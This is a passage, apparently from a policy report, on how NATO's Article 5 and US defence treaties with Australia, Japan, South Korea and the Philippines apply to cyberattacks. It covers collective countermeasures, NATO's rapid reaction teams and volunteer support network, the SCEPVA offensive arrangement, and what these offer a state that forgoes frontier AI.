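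Later that year Sorin Ducaru, the assistant secretary general responsible for the same field, told a panel that the allies had made "a conscious decision" that there was "benefit in keeping flexibility and ambiguity", as Breaking Defense reported. In his view Article 5 was never designed to have a fixed trigger. He noted that NATO's founders had never contemplated the attacks of September 2001. A list of triggers written in 1949 would presumably have left them out. Breaking Defense adds that the Soviet Union was deterred during the Cold War even though nobody could be sure that the United States would risk nuclear war for West Germany.

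Jens Stoltenberg, a later secretary general, also wanted the threshold to stay "purposefully vague". Prucková explains that an adversary that does not know where the threshold is may stay well below it.

Malek and Nelwan, who work at the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, see the opposite happening. They write that today's threats "remain deliberately below the threshold of armed conflict", and that cooperation between armed forces and civilian bodies falters in peacetime because there is no clear framework. Attackers can stay below the threshold without a published line because they can learn from experience. No cyberattack has yet led the allies to invoke Article 5, and each attack that passes without it suggests how much an attacker can get away with. The victim state cannot tell its hospitals or its parliament when outside help would come, or plan how to use it.

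NATO could publish examples of cyberattacks that could qualify and leave the harder cases open. Denmark has said that disabling air traffic control so that planes crash could qualify, and New Zealand that sabotaging a reactor's cooling system would, if it caused serious damage and loss of life. Neither government has given up its freedom to respond to other attacks. Defenders of ambiguity can argue that a published line would let attackers do everything short of it with confidence, and might commit the allies to act when they would rather not, but critics can ask for examples without asking for a precise line.

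Vagueness about the response is easier to justify. Christian-Marc Lifländer, a NATO policy adviser, said in 2014 that with cyber weapons "the moment you show what you have you lose it", because the target can repair the flaw the weapon exploits. This is a reason to conceal offensive tools, but not to conceal how many engineers an ally could expect or how soon.

Ambiguity would also be worse for a restraining state than it is for a NATO member. Shared bases, joint planning and more than seventy years of practice help reassure a NATO member about a loosely worded promise. A restraining state would have to rely largely on the wording when it gave up frontier AI.

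### Help against attacks below the threshold

Most cyberattacks will never reach the threshold, but other states can still help the victim without special legal justification. They can repair its networks at its invitation, expel the attacker's diplomats or impose lawful sanctions. The dispute is over measures that would normally be illegal, such as breaking into the attacker's servers and shutting them down. The victim state may do this as a countermeasure if it is proportionate, falls short of force and aims to make the attacker comply with the law. It is much less clear whether a more capable state may do so on the victim's behalf.

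In the Nicaragua case, the Court said that the acts it was considering "could not justify counter-measures taken by a third State". Delerue, in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, thinks this leaves room for argument. The United States had used force, which countermeasures may not involve, and the supposed victims had not asked it to act. James Crawford, who later led the UN's work on state responsibility, believed the Court could have reached a different conclusion if the victims had asked for help.

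In May 2019, Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, reopened the question of collective countermeasures by proposing that states "not directly injured may apply countermeasures" in support of a victim. According to CCDCOE's *Countermeasures*, she argued that states already defend one another against armed attacks, and should be able to respond together when diplomacy is insufficient but force would be unlawful. Four months later, France declared that collective countermeasures "are not authorised".

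By June 2025, 33 states had published views on how international law applies to cyber operations, but Delerue found that only 11 had addressed this point. Some of them focus on whether the victim has asked for help, and others on whether the attacker broke an obligation owed to every state, such as the ban on aggression. The table groups their positions as Delerue reads them.

| Position | States |
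|---|---|
| Allow countermeasures at the victim's request | Estonia (since 2021), Ireland, Costa Rica |
| Allow countermeasures over obligations owed to all states | Poland, Ireland, Costa Rica, Austria, Colombia |
| Open to the idea, or unclear | New Zealand, United Kingdom, Denmark |
| Do not consider collective countermeasures lawful at present | France, Canada |

Support based on obligations owed to all states would help few victims of cyberattacks. Austria itself says that cyber activities "would rarely breach such an obligation". Canada objects that too few states have acted on the supposed right to take countermeasures on another state's behalf, or expressed a belief that it exists. The record supports this objection, since Delerue knows of no state that has publicly justified any cyber operation as a countermeasure, even on its own behalf.

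Both sides appeal to the inequality between states. Ireland points out that some victims lack the technology to respond alone. Brazil, which questions whether the law on countermeasures is settled, cites the complaint that material inequality between states makes countermeasures prone to abuse. A restraining state has reason to take both points seriously, because it would need a stronger state's help and might one day be that state's target.

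At the Tallinn centre's 2025 CyCon conference, two members of the US Marine Corps' cyberspace command proposed a way to regulate such help. Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025), in *Police Your Own*, argue that the current law gives victims a "perverse incentive" to exaggerate, because they must claim an armed attack to bring in a third state. They adapt the "unwilling or unable" test, which some governments use to justify force against armed groups in a country that will not or cannot stop them. Before taking countermeasures for a victim, a state would consider:

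- whether the victim consents and cooperates;
- how necessary outside intervention is, given the threat and the victim's weakness;
- what result the countermeasures should achieve, and against whom;
- whether they comply with the ordinary law of countermeasures.

If a state was responsible for the attack, the helper would act against that state. If criminals were responsible and their host government could stop them but would not, the helper would pressure the government. If the government could not stop them, the helper would target the criminals directly.

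The proposal depends on every state having a duty to prevent harmful cyber activity from its territory. Most NATO allies regard this duty as binding, but ComplexDiscovery reports that Britain and the United States, two of the allies best equipped to help, do not think it has become law in cyberspace. The argument is weakest where the host government is unable to act. A government that makes a reasonable effort and fails has not obviously broken a duty to try, and without a breach there are no grounds for a countermeasure. Strasberg and Gherezghiher would also let "extreme necessity" override a victim's lack of consent, although the Court requires the victim to request help even after an armed attack.

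A guarantor and a restraining state could not settle the matter between themselves, because their treaty would not take away an outside attacker's rights. They would have a stronger position if the likely attackers had joined the same AI agreement. All the parties could then promise one another not to attack any member, which would give each of them a legal interest in the promise. Even then, general international law leaves uncertain whether members other than the victim could take countermeasures, so the agreement would have to say that they could.

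## What can NATO do for an ally under cyberattack?

NATO's specialists reached Estonia in May 2007 only on the twelfth day of the attacks. The alliance now has a small team that should be able to leave within 24 hours, a system for connecting a victim with volunteers in other countries, and an arrangement through which allies can attack an adversary's networks in support of a NATO operation. *How NATO is facing mounting cybersecurity challenges* (Crowther, 2026) explains that almost all of the alliance's cyber capability belongs to its members' security services, and that NATO can use it only if they agree to its request.

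### A team of six

NATO began work on the rapid reaction teams in 2011, under that year's cyber policy. NATO (2012) described a permanent core of six specialists, joined by other experts as each mission required. They would bring satellite telephones and equipment for collecting digital evidence, examining infected machines and looking for further weaknesses. A team would respond within 24 hours of activation. Alex Vandurme, an engineer at the centre that defends NATO's networks, called the idea "a version of the military principle of mutual assistance and collective defence".

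NATO designed its cyber rapid reaction teams mainly for countries that struggled to defend themselves. In AFCEA's *Alliance to Deploy Cyber Rapid Reaction Team*, Suleyman Anil, the head of NATO's cyber defence section, said they would deal with significant attacks on critical infrastructure, not "small incidents or day-to-day attacks". They could also work remotely. He admitted that the team did not yet have proper resources, but said NATO would send one that same day if it had to.

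NATO had expected its cyber-defence rapid reaction teams to be operational by the end of 2012, but the timetable slipped. AFP's *NATO to set up cyber-defence rapid reaction teams* (2013) reports that ministers agreed in June 2013 to set up teams to protect NATO's own systems. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, then secretary general, said that responding to allies' requests was something to look into in "a second phase". By 2015 NATO was describing the teams as available to allies too.

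Approval of requests also moved to a higher level. Under the 2012 plan, an ally's request would go to the Cyber Defence Management Board, a body of NATO officials, and only a non-member's request needed the North Atlantic Council's endorsement. Three years later, NATO (2015) described the Council as deciding on help for allies as well, and Crowther describes the same rule in 2026. One ally's objection is then enough to stop NATO from sending six technicians, just as it is enough to block a decision under Article 5. The 24-hour target is realistic only if all the members agree quickly.

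The team would often work on a network it had never seen. Jean-François Agneessens, one of its members in 2015, called deployment a last resort and said the team might not know beforehand what software it would face. Anil called it "a modest resource" that national experts would reinforce. Six specialists could work out how intruders got in and help a government plan its recovery, but they could not rebuild several thousand wiped computers, and they would be badly stretched if three allies needed them in the same week. They are based in Mons, Belgium, at the centre that defends NATO's own networks. In 2015 that centre was dealing with about ten sophisticated attacks a day. An attack on the whole alliance would keep the centre busy at the same time as allies were asking for its staff.

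Both deployments that NATO described in 2015 were exercises. In one, the team went to an airbase in Greece where, in the scenario, activists had taken control of a surveillance aircraft's detection system. In the other, it had to restore a drone control centre in a fictional country.

NATO does not appear to have publicly documented sending a team to an ally under real attack. In September 2022, while Albania and Montenegro were dealing with serious attacks, NPR Illinois (2022) reported that US teams were working in both countries. NATO had condemned the attack and was in touch with both governments, but it had not sent a team. A deployment elsewhere could have stayed secret, since victims have reasons not to reveal how badly their networks failed. Even if secret help repaired a network, it would not reassure other states that they would be helped too.

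Allies can also seek help outside NATO's own structures. The United States runs hunt-forward operations, in which military teams search a partner's networks for intruders at the partner's invitation. The EU has response teams that are meant to complement NATO's, according to PESCO's *Cyber Rapid Response Teams and Mutual Assistance in Cyber Security (CRRT)* (2025).

### Volunteers at a distance

NATO announced a new cyber response initiative in June 2022, after months of Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine, as C4ISRNET reported in *NATO forging cyber response force amid growing Russian, Chinese threats* (2022). A year later, at the Vilnius summit, the allies launched a clearing house called the Virtual Cyber Incident Support Capability.

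When an ally under attack asks for support, NATO connects it with designated contacts in other allied governments, who offer what they can. NATO gives malware analysis, digital forensics and threat intelligence as examples. Malware analysts take apart a copy of the malicious program to learn what it does and how to remove it. Forensic specialists use logs and copies of disks to reconstruct how the intruders got in and what they touched. Threat intelligence is what other governments already know about the attackers and their methods. The experts can do most of this from their own offices. NATO coordinates the offers, but the experts work for national governments, which decide whether to volunteer them.

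In some respects, this arrangement suits cyberattacks better than a travelling team. Analysts in five countries could work for three victims at once, and one who had seen the same malware a month earlier might save the others days of work. But the victim cannot know in advance how many volunteers it will get. If the same attackers were threatening the whole alliance, governments would want their best people working on their own country's defence.

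The allies first tested the capability in April 2025, nearly two years after launching it, according to *Cyber Solidarity in the Making* (Alatalu, 2025), a paper from an Estonian defence think tank. Agencies from 20 allies spent five days coordinating their responses to simulated attacks on critical national infrastructure. Czechia organised the exercise, and GovConExec's *NATO Exercise Tests Coordinated Allied Cybersecurity Response* adds that experts from Slovenia and Sweden helped design the attack.

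A government under attack would have to decide how much to show its helpers. Logs and disk copies from a power company reveal its remaining weaknesses as well as the intruders' tracks, and that information would interest even a friendly intelligence service. The company may also own the data and want a say in whether it is shared. In 2012 Anil already named legal questions and security clearances as obstacles to work with national experts and private firms. Remote help makes this somewhat easier, because a victim can send out a malware sample without letting anyone into the network. Confirming that the intruders have gone takes much deeper access, and would go faster if both governments had agreed on the terms of that access before the attack.

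The allies first used the support capability as part of a larger exercise at Cyber Coalition 2025, NATO's annual cyber exercise, according to Fiorenza's *Special Report* for the defence publisher Janes. More than 1,300 people from 29 allies and seven partner countries took part. Greece, Luxembourg and Montenegro were the only allies that did not, although criminals had held Montenegro's government files to ransom three years earlier. The 2026 exercise was about the same size, according to the Ukrainian news report *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (InternetUA, 2026). Participants, including Ukrainians, practised protecting critical infrastructure and keeping command and communications systems running through large attacks.

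The Washington think tank FDD (2026) describes an exercise at JATEC, a joint NATO-Ukraine training centre, in which the NATO teams coordinated less well than a real crisis would require. Besides detecting the attacks, allies had to share information and agree on decisions while cyber, physical and information systems were all failing at once.

Crowther reports that the allies tightened their Cyber Defence Pledge in 2026. It now requires security assessments for all critical infrastructure sectors, notification of incidents within 24 hours, participation in joint exercises and open reporting of each ally's spending. Faster notification should be useful, because allies can't offer help with an attack they don't know about. But the requirements mainly concern each ally's own preparation, and none of them obliges an ally to offer help when another requests it.

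### A new centre, more money and OpenAI

At the 2024 Washington summit, NATO announced that it would develop its existing cyber security centre in Mons into an Integrated Cyber Defence Centre by 2028. In a speech covered by UK Defence Journal's *Rutte no one stands alone in NATO on cyber defence*, Secretary General Mark Rutte said the new centre would bring together civilian, military and industry specialists to monitor cyberspace continuously. Better monitoring could give an ally earlier warning. However, the existing centre protects NATO's own networks, which do not include those of an ally's hospitals.

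NATO's yearly spending on cyber defence has risen tenfold, from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to InternetUA. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, the assistant secretary general responsible for cyber defence, links the increase partly to threats from Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. He also says that years could once pass between the discovery of a software flaw and its use by attackers, and that AI could cut this to hours or even minutes.

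In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would work with NATO under its Daybreak programme, which uses frontier models to find software flaws, analyse threats and speed up incident response. NATO is also expanding its work with Microsoft and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and ESET. *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* (DiMolfetta and Konkel, 2026) reports that the alliance already uses AI to hunt for weaknesses in its own systems. Some of this work will probably benefit others, because when a software maker repairs a flaw that NATO has found, every user of that software can install the repair. But a country would still have to find any flaws specific to its own power grid's control system.

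NATO depends on AI companies much as a restraining state would, though it has far more bargaining power. It also depends on companies for ordinary infrastructure. At a conference in Brussels on 18 November, NATO acknowledged that it increasingly relies on commercial systems outside military control to communicate and move forces (The Brussels Times, *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify*, 2026). Ellermann-Kingombe wanted exercises to include "surge support" and decisions about priorities. In a large attack, someone would have to decide which customers a company's engineers helped first, and the company might not let NATO make that decision.

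If attackers can exploit a new flaw within minutes, help that arrives a day later can only limit the damage. The most valuable help would then come before the attack, through access to tools that find flaws and people who know how to repair them safely. NATO is now buying this kind of help for itself.

### Offensive help under national command

Repairing a network does not stop the attacker from trying again. An ally might want someone to shut down the servers behind an attack or, in a war, to disable an enemy's air defences. NATO conducts no offensive cyber operations itself and relies instead on an arrangement called Sovereign Cyber Effects Provided Voluntarily by Allies, or SCEPVA.

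The arrangement took shape around 2018, when NATO began setting up its Cyberspace Operations Centre to bring such effects into its operations. *Five good reasons for NATO's pragmatic approach to offensive cyberspace operations* (Jensen, 2022) reports that Denmark told NATO that year that it was willing to provide "cyber weapons". NATO avoided that term, and Jensen, a major in the Danish army, suspects that the 29 members had trouble finding common ground. By Jensen's count, at least 16 members had offensive capabilities or were trying to acquire them, and at least nine of those had pledged to make them available for NATO operations.

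Jensen's article and a summary by C2COE, a NATO-accredited centre that studies command and control, together show how an operation would run:

1. A NATO commander asks for an effect, such as silencing an air-defence radar for an hour.
2. An ally that thinks it can produce the effect may offer to do so. No ally has to respond, and allies can also propose effects that nobody has requested.
3. NATO accepts or declines the offer.
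4. If NATO accepts, the ally plans and carries out the operation with its own people and tools, under national command and according to its own reading of international law.

The ally providing the cyber operation need not tell the others what software it used, which machines it struck or when. They may not even find out how well the operation worked. Jensen points out that allies know more about one another's nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France each decide alone whether to use theirs, but the weapons' general effects are well known, and NATO has had a Nuclear Planning Group since 1966.

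Sovereign Cyber Effects Provided Voluntarily by Allies (SCEPVA) supports NATO operations, so it would do little for an ally whose only problem was that attackers had encrypted a ministry's computers. If the cyberattack fell below the threshold of an armed attack, another ally that broke into the attacker's servers in response would also face the unresolved question of whether one state may take countermeasures on behalf of another.

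### Why a tool may work only once

An air force can sometimes overcome stronger defences by sending more aircraft, but an advanced cyber tool usually works only while the target is unaware of the weakness it exploits, such as a zero-day or an employee who will click on the wrong message. Governments therefore tell very few people about these weaknesses, even among allies.

A cyberattack by one ally can reveal the flaw it exploits. Once the target finds and repairs the flaw, the attacker loses a tool that may have taken a long time to develop. Another ally may have been saving the same flaw for a more important target, and its tool stops working too. Spies who were using the flaw to read the target's messages lose their access. To avoid such accidents, allies would have to tell one another which flaws they held and whom they were spying on, which they are very reluctant to do.

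The target of a cyberweapon can also keep a copy of it. Stuxnet, malicious code that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, was allegedly the work of the United States and Israel, and by September 2010 criminals had adapted parts of it to attack others. Jensen also traces the 2017 outbreaks, WannaCry and NotPetya, to tools that the US National Security Agency had lost. An ally that uses a sophisticated cyberweapon for NATO therefore runs some risk that future attackers will reuse it against NATO.

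These reasons justify hiding the best tools, but governments hide ordinary ones too. Some offensive software is probably little different from what criminals already buy and sell, and allies could share it with little risk. Jensen finds that states appear to classify it as strictly as their best tools. This may partly reflect the habits of the intelligence services that first developed these operations. If governments separated standard tools from custom-made ones, NATO could plan with the standard ones much as it does with other equipment.

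AI could weaken the case for secrecy, because a government that can find a new software flaw in hours loses less when it uses one up. But its target could use similar AI to find and fix the same flaw first, so a stock of secret tools would become a less reliable basis for a promise to defend an ally.

### What the commander has to take on trust

Suppose an ally offers to switch off an enemy's air defences by cyberattack for twenty minutes while NATO aircraft pass overhead. Engineers can test a bomb against a model of its target, but the ally cannot rehearse on the enemy's network without risking discovery. A routine update the night before could also defeat the tool without anyone outside the enemy's forces noticing. To judge the danger to the pilots, the commander would need to know how the operation worked, which the ally has good reason not to explain.

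The commander can take the ally's word or use another method, such as bombing the radars. Jensen expects commanders to choose another method more often as the consequences of failure grow. If that is right, NATO would tend to use SCEPVA in the operations where success mattered least.

A cyberattack that one ally carries out for NATO could fail, spread beyond its target or escalate the conflict. NATO governments disagree about how international law applies to cyber operations, so another member might consider the attack illegal even if the ally carrying it out considers it lawful. That ally is formally responsible, but the others may still share the political blame.

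Allies do not all have to trust each other with the same amount of detail about what they offer. The United States could probably expect NATO to accept its offers without much explanation. A small country like Denmark would find it hard to refuse if Washington asked for details, but would try to share them only with Washington. Jensen thinks much of the coordination would happen through private conversations with the strongest member.

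### Deliberate design, slow delivery

C2COE's *Not a Flaw, but by Design* (2026) defends the arrangement, which it calls "command without control". It argues that SCEPVA is an "adaptive response" to the fact that cyber capabilities belong to sovereign states. NATO can use effects that it could not otherwise have, and the allies keep their secrets. Four years earlier, Jensen had similarly described SCEPVA as a practical way for NATO to train and develop its doctrine despite the secrecy. If NATO demanded full disclosure, many allies would probably offer nothing, or would act alone without telling anyone. NATO nevertheless concedes in its own doctrine that SCEPVA is not the most effective way to use the allies' combined potential.

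Critics had already objected that voluntary offers would come too late. *Sharing Cyber Capabilities within the Alliance* (Kallberg, Arnold and Hamilton, 2022), written at the US Army Cyber Institute, warns that it could take days or even weeks for one ally to explain its need and another to decide whether to help. A modern war might not leave that much time. The article also argues that collective defence implies an obligation, which conflicts with making every contribution optional.

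One proposal is for pairs of allies to agree before a conflict on which cyber tools they will share. Each pair would classify tools by the strength of the expected effect, the risk of uncontrolled spread and the type of target. For example, country X might agree to give country Y tools for attacking air defences, up to level 5 for effect and level 3 for risk of spread. X need not reveal which tools it has, or whether it has any at the top level. If Y asks for help in a war, X hands over the strongest suitable tool at once, because it has already made the political decision.

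The plan would save time, but it would expose the provider to more risk than SCEPVA does. Under SCEPVA the ally providing help uses the tool itself, whereas under the plan X would give its tool to a foreign military that might mishandle it. The plan would also improve reliability less than speed. X can authorise a level 5 tool in peacetime and still have no working tool at that level when Y asks for help, because the target has since updated its software.

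C2COE and the critics can both be right. Governments have sound reasons for keeping their cyber weapons under national control, and those reasons explain SCEPVA's design, but they give an ally under attack no reason to count on SCEPVA.

### Promised help and possible help

Article 5 lets each ally choose how to help. No ally has promised to send the victim of a cyberattack a rapid reaction team or a forensic analyst, or to carry out an offensive operation on its behalf. NATO has created procedures, contacts and exercises that make such help possible and allow a willing government to provide it faster and better. Alatalu describes NATO as "glue" between capabilities that its members own, and considers NATO deliberately vague about the resources and mechanisms behind collective cyber defence.

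Article 5 does not promise any tanks either, but NATO has long known roughly what tanks its members have. It assesses the forces they pledge and plans around them. During the Cold War, the European allies supplied most of the ground forces and the United States provided most of the long-range power. The promise was loosely worded, but it became believable because both friends and enemies could see the forces behind it. NATO has started to do something similar for cyber defence, with targets for national capabilities and regular exercises, but it keeps no such inventory for offensive operations. The EU has gone further on defence by creating a reserve of private companies to assist its members.

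A restraining state outside the alliance would be in a weaker position than any member, because NATO has always required Council approval to help outsiders. To rely on a guarantor, the state would need to know how many specialists were on call, what access they would have to its networks, and which official could send them without waiting for 32 governments to agree. Such terms would be a burden on guarantors, because specialists on call for another country might be needed at home in the same crisis.

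## What has the United States promised Japan, Australia and other treaty allies?

The United States has defence treaties with several Pacific countries that are almost as old as NATO, and none of them mentions computers. Governments extended these treaties to cyberattacks without amending them, as NATO did in Wales, but through joint statements issued after meetings of ministers or presidents. The statements promise quite different things, although the press often treated them as equivalent.

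### Four allies, five texts

The first of these commitments was with Australia, three years before the Wales summit. The ANZUS treaty of 1951 linked Australia with New Zealand and the United States. In the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-Australia Ministerial Consultations 2011 Joint Statement on Cyberspace* (2011), the American and Australian foreign and defence ministers said that if a cyberattack threatened the territorial integrity, political independence or security of either country, the two "would consult together and determine appropriate options". The ministers did not say that a cyberattack could be an armed attack. Their wording follows the treaty's clause on consultation, so it is closer to NATO's Article 4 than to Article 5.

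American officials described it more boldly. One said the statement would declare that the treaty "applies to cyber space" (Stewart 2011, *Cyber threats added to US-Australia defense treaty*).

In April 2019, U.S. and Japanese ministers affirmed in the *Joint Statement of the Security Consultative Committee* (2019) that a cyberattack "could, in certain circumstances, constitute an armed attack" under Article V of their security treaty. They would decide case by case, in close consultation, when one did. They also emphasised "as a matter of priority" that each country must develop the means to protect its own networks and critical infrastructure, much as NATO leaders had in 2014.

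The Japan Times (2019) called this the first such guarantee in any of America's bilateral alliances, which is fair if a promise to consult does not count as a guarantee. It also warned that the guarantee would mean little until the two allies clarified what counts as an armed attack in cyberspace.

In April 2023 President Joe Biden and South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol recognised that "the Alliance applies to cyberspace", according to the White House's *Leaders' Joint Statement in Commemoration of the 70th Anniversary of the Alliance* (2023). That passage mentions neither the two countries' Mutual Defense Treaty nor armed attack. *Mutual Defense in Cyberspace*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the leaders declared that the treaty applies to cyberspace. But in remarks reported by The Record, Yoon said they had agreed on "getting the ball rolling on discussions" about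 applying it.

The explicit promise to South Korea followed on 31 October 2024. The joint statement published by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) uses almost the same words as the Japanese text, but cites Article III of the Korean treaty instead of Article V. It adds that attacks in space could also qualify. Dawn's *Allies say 1953 mutual defence treaty extends to cyber, space threats* quotes the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, saying that attacks which "clearly challenge the security of the alliance" could lead the allies to invoke Article III.

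The United States has promised the Philippines the least on cyber defence. In May 2023 the two countries adopted *The United States and the Republic of the Philippines Bilateral Defense Guidelines*. One paragraph says that an armed attack on either country's forces, aircraft or public vessels anywhere in the South China Sea would invoke their mutual defence treaty. The next recognises that threats may arise in several domains, including cyberspace. The Pentagon's *Bilateral Defense Guidelines Fact Sheet* also separates these two points. A Philippine official could argue that the treaty covers a cyberattack that sinks a coast guard ship, but it would probably do so even without the guidelines.

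| Ally and year | What the text says about cyberattacks | Cyberattack as armed attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2011 | The two countries would consult and determine options | Not mentioned |
| Japan, 2019 | One could trigger Article V, decided case by case | Yes, "in certain circumstances" |
| South Korea, April 2023 | The alliance "applies to cyberspace" | Not mentioned |
| Philippines, May 2023 | Threats may arise in cyberspace | Not stated |
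| South Korea, October 2024 | One could trigger Article III, decided case by case | Yes, "in certain circumstances" |

The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, describes the Japanese announcement as an echo of the Australian one, but their terms differ. Australia can call for talks over any cyberattack that threatens its security, which might include a long campaign against its hospitals that never amounted to an armed attack. Japan has to show that the attack was much worse, but it can then invoke the part of its treaty that deals with war. The weaker Australian text may be more useful for most of the attacks a country is likely to suffer.

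### What "act to meet the common danger" requires

The joint statements can only bring a cyberattack under the existing treaties, which commit their parties to less than many people assume. Under ANZUS, each party recognises that an armed attack on another in the Pacific area "would be dangerous to its own peace and safety" and declares that it "would act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". The treaties with Japan, South Korea and the Philippines are very similar.

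The Pacific treaties commit the United States to act against a danger but do not explicitly require it to help the country under attack, whereas under NATO's Article 5 each ally "will assist" the victim. The international lawyer Erika de Wet concludes in the Lieber Institute's *A Tale of Tenacity, Tensions, and Ambiguity* that the Pacific duty essentially amounts to consulting and considering a response. She writes that this has fed a "fear of abandonment" among virtually all of America's allies in the region.

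The legal gap is narrower than it looks, since NATO's Article 5 also lets each ally choose the action it "deems necessary". More of the difference lies in how many governments make the promise and how they reach decisions. If the United States failed to help a NATO member, that member could still turn to thirty other governments, while Japan's treaty gives it only one guarantor. But Japan needs to persuade only the United States. No third government can block a decision between Tokyo and Washington, as any ally can in the North Atlantic Council, so a willing president could respond much faster.

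The reference to constitutional processes also matters less for cyber help than for troops. An American president who wanted to go to war over a cyberattack on Seoul would face questions about the role of Congress. Sending analysts to clean up a ministry's network would raise far fewer questions, and no one would have to determine that an armed attack had occurred.

The treaties' geographic limits are a bigger problem. The Japanese treaty covers armed attacks "in the territories under the administration of Japan", and the Korean one covers territory under each party's administrative control in the Pacific area. De Wet discusses these limits in connection with disputed islands, but they are at least as hard to apply to computers. If attackers destroyed a Japanese ministry's records in a European data centre, the victims would be in Japan but the damaged machines would be in Europe. The 2019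 statement does not specify which location determines whether the treaty applies.

Allies also worry about unwanted help. Japan maintains that the United States may act in collective self-defence under the treaty only in consultation with Japan, and only if Japan is exercising its own right of self-defence. This is consistent with the International Court of Justice's requirement that the victim ask for help. De Wet explains that Japan fears being drawn into a proxy conflict with China or Russia, while the United States fears a reading so strict that it could not strike first against a missile threat. The same disagreement could arise within minutes over a cyberattack if American operators saw it coming and wanted to disable its source before Japan had decided how to respond.

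### What stands behind the words

The U.S. State Department's *US International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) lists four cases in which the United States and "certain allies" had affirmed that their treaty obligations apply in cyberspace: ANZUS in 2011, NATO in 2014, Japan in 2019 and South Korea in 2023. The list omits the Philippines, which supports the narrow reading of the 2023 guidelines. For South Korea, the strategy counts the vague statement of April 2023 because the explicit one did not yet exist.

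The strategy also commits the State and Defense Departments to "pre-contingency planning" with allies. This is the most practical idea in the passage, because without such planning two governments would have to agree in the middle of a crisis on what "certain circumstances" means. The strategy does not specify what the plans should contain.

A separate part of the same document describes help for allies and partners hit by serious cyberattacks, including advice from cyber experts at embassies, searches for intruders, malware analysis and aid projects. The department offers this help "as appropriate", and the victim does not need to have a treaty or show that it has suffered an armed attack. The help a victim would probably want first is therefore separate from the mutual defence clauses.

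South Korea's cooperation with the United States has developed most visibly. In November 2023 the two defence ministers committed to a first bilateral cyber exercise and to South Korean participation in Cyber Flag, an annual American-led exercise, according to the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *55th Security Consultative Meeting Joint Communique* (2023). Two years later their successors reported that both exercises had improved the alliance's abilities. The two countries also share malware signatures and other technical evidence about North Korean operations.

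CSIS nevertheless finds several obstacles to the United States and South Korea jointly naming an attacker. Secrecy rules limit what each can show the other, their legal standards for evidence differ, and South Korea's trade with China may make it reluctant to accuse Beijing. An ally that could not agree with Washington on who was responsible would have trouble invoking Article III. Much of what North Korea does would not qualify under the article in any case. CSIS cites UN reports of nearly 60 attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, which took around $3 billion. That money may help to pay for nuclear weapons, but theft falls well short of what is usually understood as an armed attack.

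In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed an active cyber defence law that lets the government analyse certain communications data crossing the country's borders to detect attacks. The law also lets police and, in the most serious cases, the Self-Defense Forces break into the servers behind an attack and disable them, even if it falls short of an armed attack. The 2019 statement does not commit the United States to help Japan against attacks below that threshold. The new law makes Japan a more capable partner but does not change America's obligations.

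Australia's closest support comes from the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand that predates the internet. A partner's intelligence service could warn Australia before an attack began, whereas the 2011 statement provides only for talks once an attack has begun.

No government is known to have requested help under any of these treaties because of a cyberattack. The only time a government has invoked one was after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Australia invoked ANZUS in support of the United States. Allies may have asked privately for technical help without citing a treaty, and would probably have preferred to do so.

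### Has the Trump administration repeated the promises?

The best evidence concerns South Korea, but it is inconclusive. The Pentagon's *57th Security Consultative Meeting Joint Communique* (2025), issued after the US and South Korean defence ministers met that November, reaffirms their commitment to uphold the treaty and praises their cyber exercises. It does not say that a cyberattack could trigger Article III of the treaty.

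The Trump administration has not repeated the explicit promise in its defence communiqué, but it does not appear to have renounced it. The U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *56th Security Consultative Meeting Joint Communique* (2024) also omits the promise, and the United States and South Korea adopted it the next day, at a meeting that also included their foreign ministers. Leaving the clause out of a defence communiqué was therefore normal practice under Biden.

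The annual Korea-US security meeting planned for 2026 could have shown more about what the United States has promised. *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027* (Bahk, 2026) reports that it slipped from October to November, then to December, and finally to early 2027. Washington blamed its officials' schedules.

Working-level cooperation has continued. American, Japanese and South Korean diplomats held the fifth meeting of their group on North Korean cyber threats in Washington in June 2026, according to the South Korean news report *北사이버 위협 대응…한미일 외교당국 美서 실무회의* (이, 2026). The group was set up in 2023 and has kept meeting since the presidency changed hands in both the United States and South Korea.

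The emphasis has shifted towards what allies do for themselves. In May 2026 the Pentagon described greater burden-sharing by allies as one of four main lines of effort in its new defence strategy. The Korea Economic Institute of America's *What America-First Cybersecurity Means for the U.S.-South Korea Alliance* predicts that both governments will put less emphasis on directly challenging adversaries in cyberspace, which it says leaves critical questions about joint defence unanswered. Garcia (2026), also at the institute, looks for common ground in training more specialists and encouraging companies to invest in security. These measures are sensible, but they concern preparation and give South Korea little indication of what Washington would do in a crisis.

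Doubts about the wider alliance could matter more than a missing clause about cyberattacks, because such a clause will not reassure an ally that doubts the United States would defend it against an invasion. CNA's *South Korea and US vow close cooperation on North Korea* (2026) reports that Donald Trump's overture to North Korea's leader in August and his criticism of Seoul worried analysts about the strain on America's alliances in Asia.

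This evidence does not show whether the United States would still agree to the Japanese or Australian wording today. Both texts stand until someone contradicts them, but neither government can treat South Korea's experience as confirmation of the promise it received.

### Quick to make, easy to let lapse

Allies can extend a treaty quickly by joint statement. The United States and South Korea went from a vague sentence to an explicit clause in eighteen months, and neither legislature had to vote on it. NATO took seven years after the attacks on Estonia to issue the Wales declaration. If Japan or South Korea agreed not to develop frontier AI, ministers could issue a similar statement about AI-enabled attacks after a single meeting. The statement might not add much in law, since a treaty that covers an armed attack by computer presumably covers one that an AI system helped to carry out. The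 ally would gain more from a promise of defensive tools or specialists, which the old treaties do not specify. A state that agreed to the same restraint but had no defence treaty could not be covered this way.

A later government can abandon a statement just as easily. It can stop repeating the words without giving notice or announcing a change. The ally then cannot tell whether the omission was deliberate or a drafting accident, and an attacker may test whether the commitment still holds.

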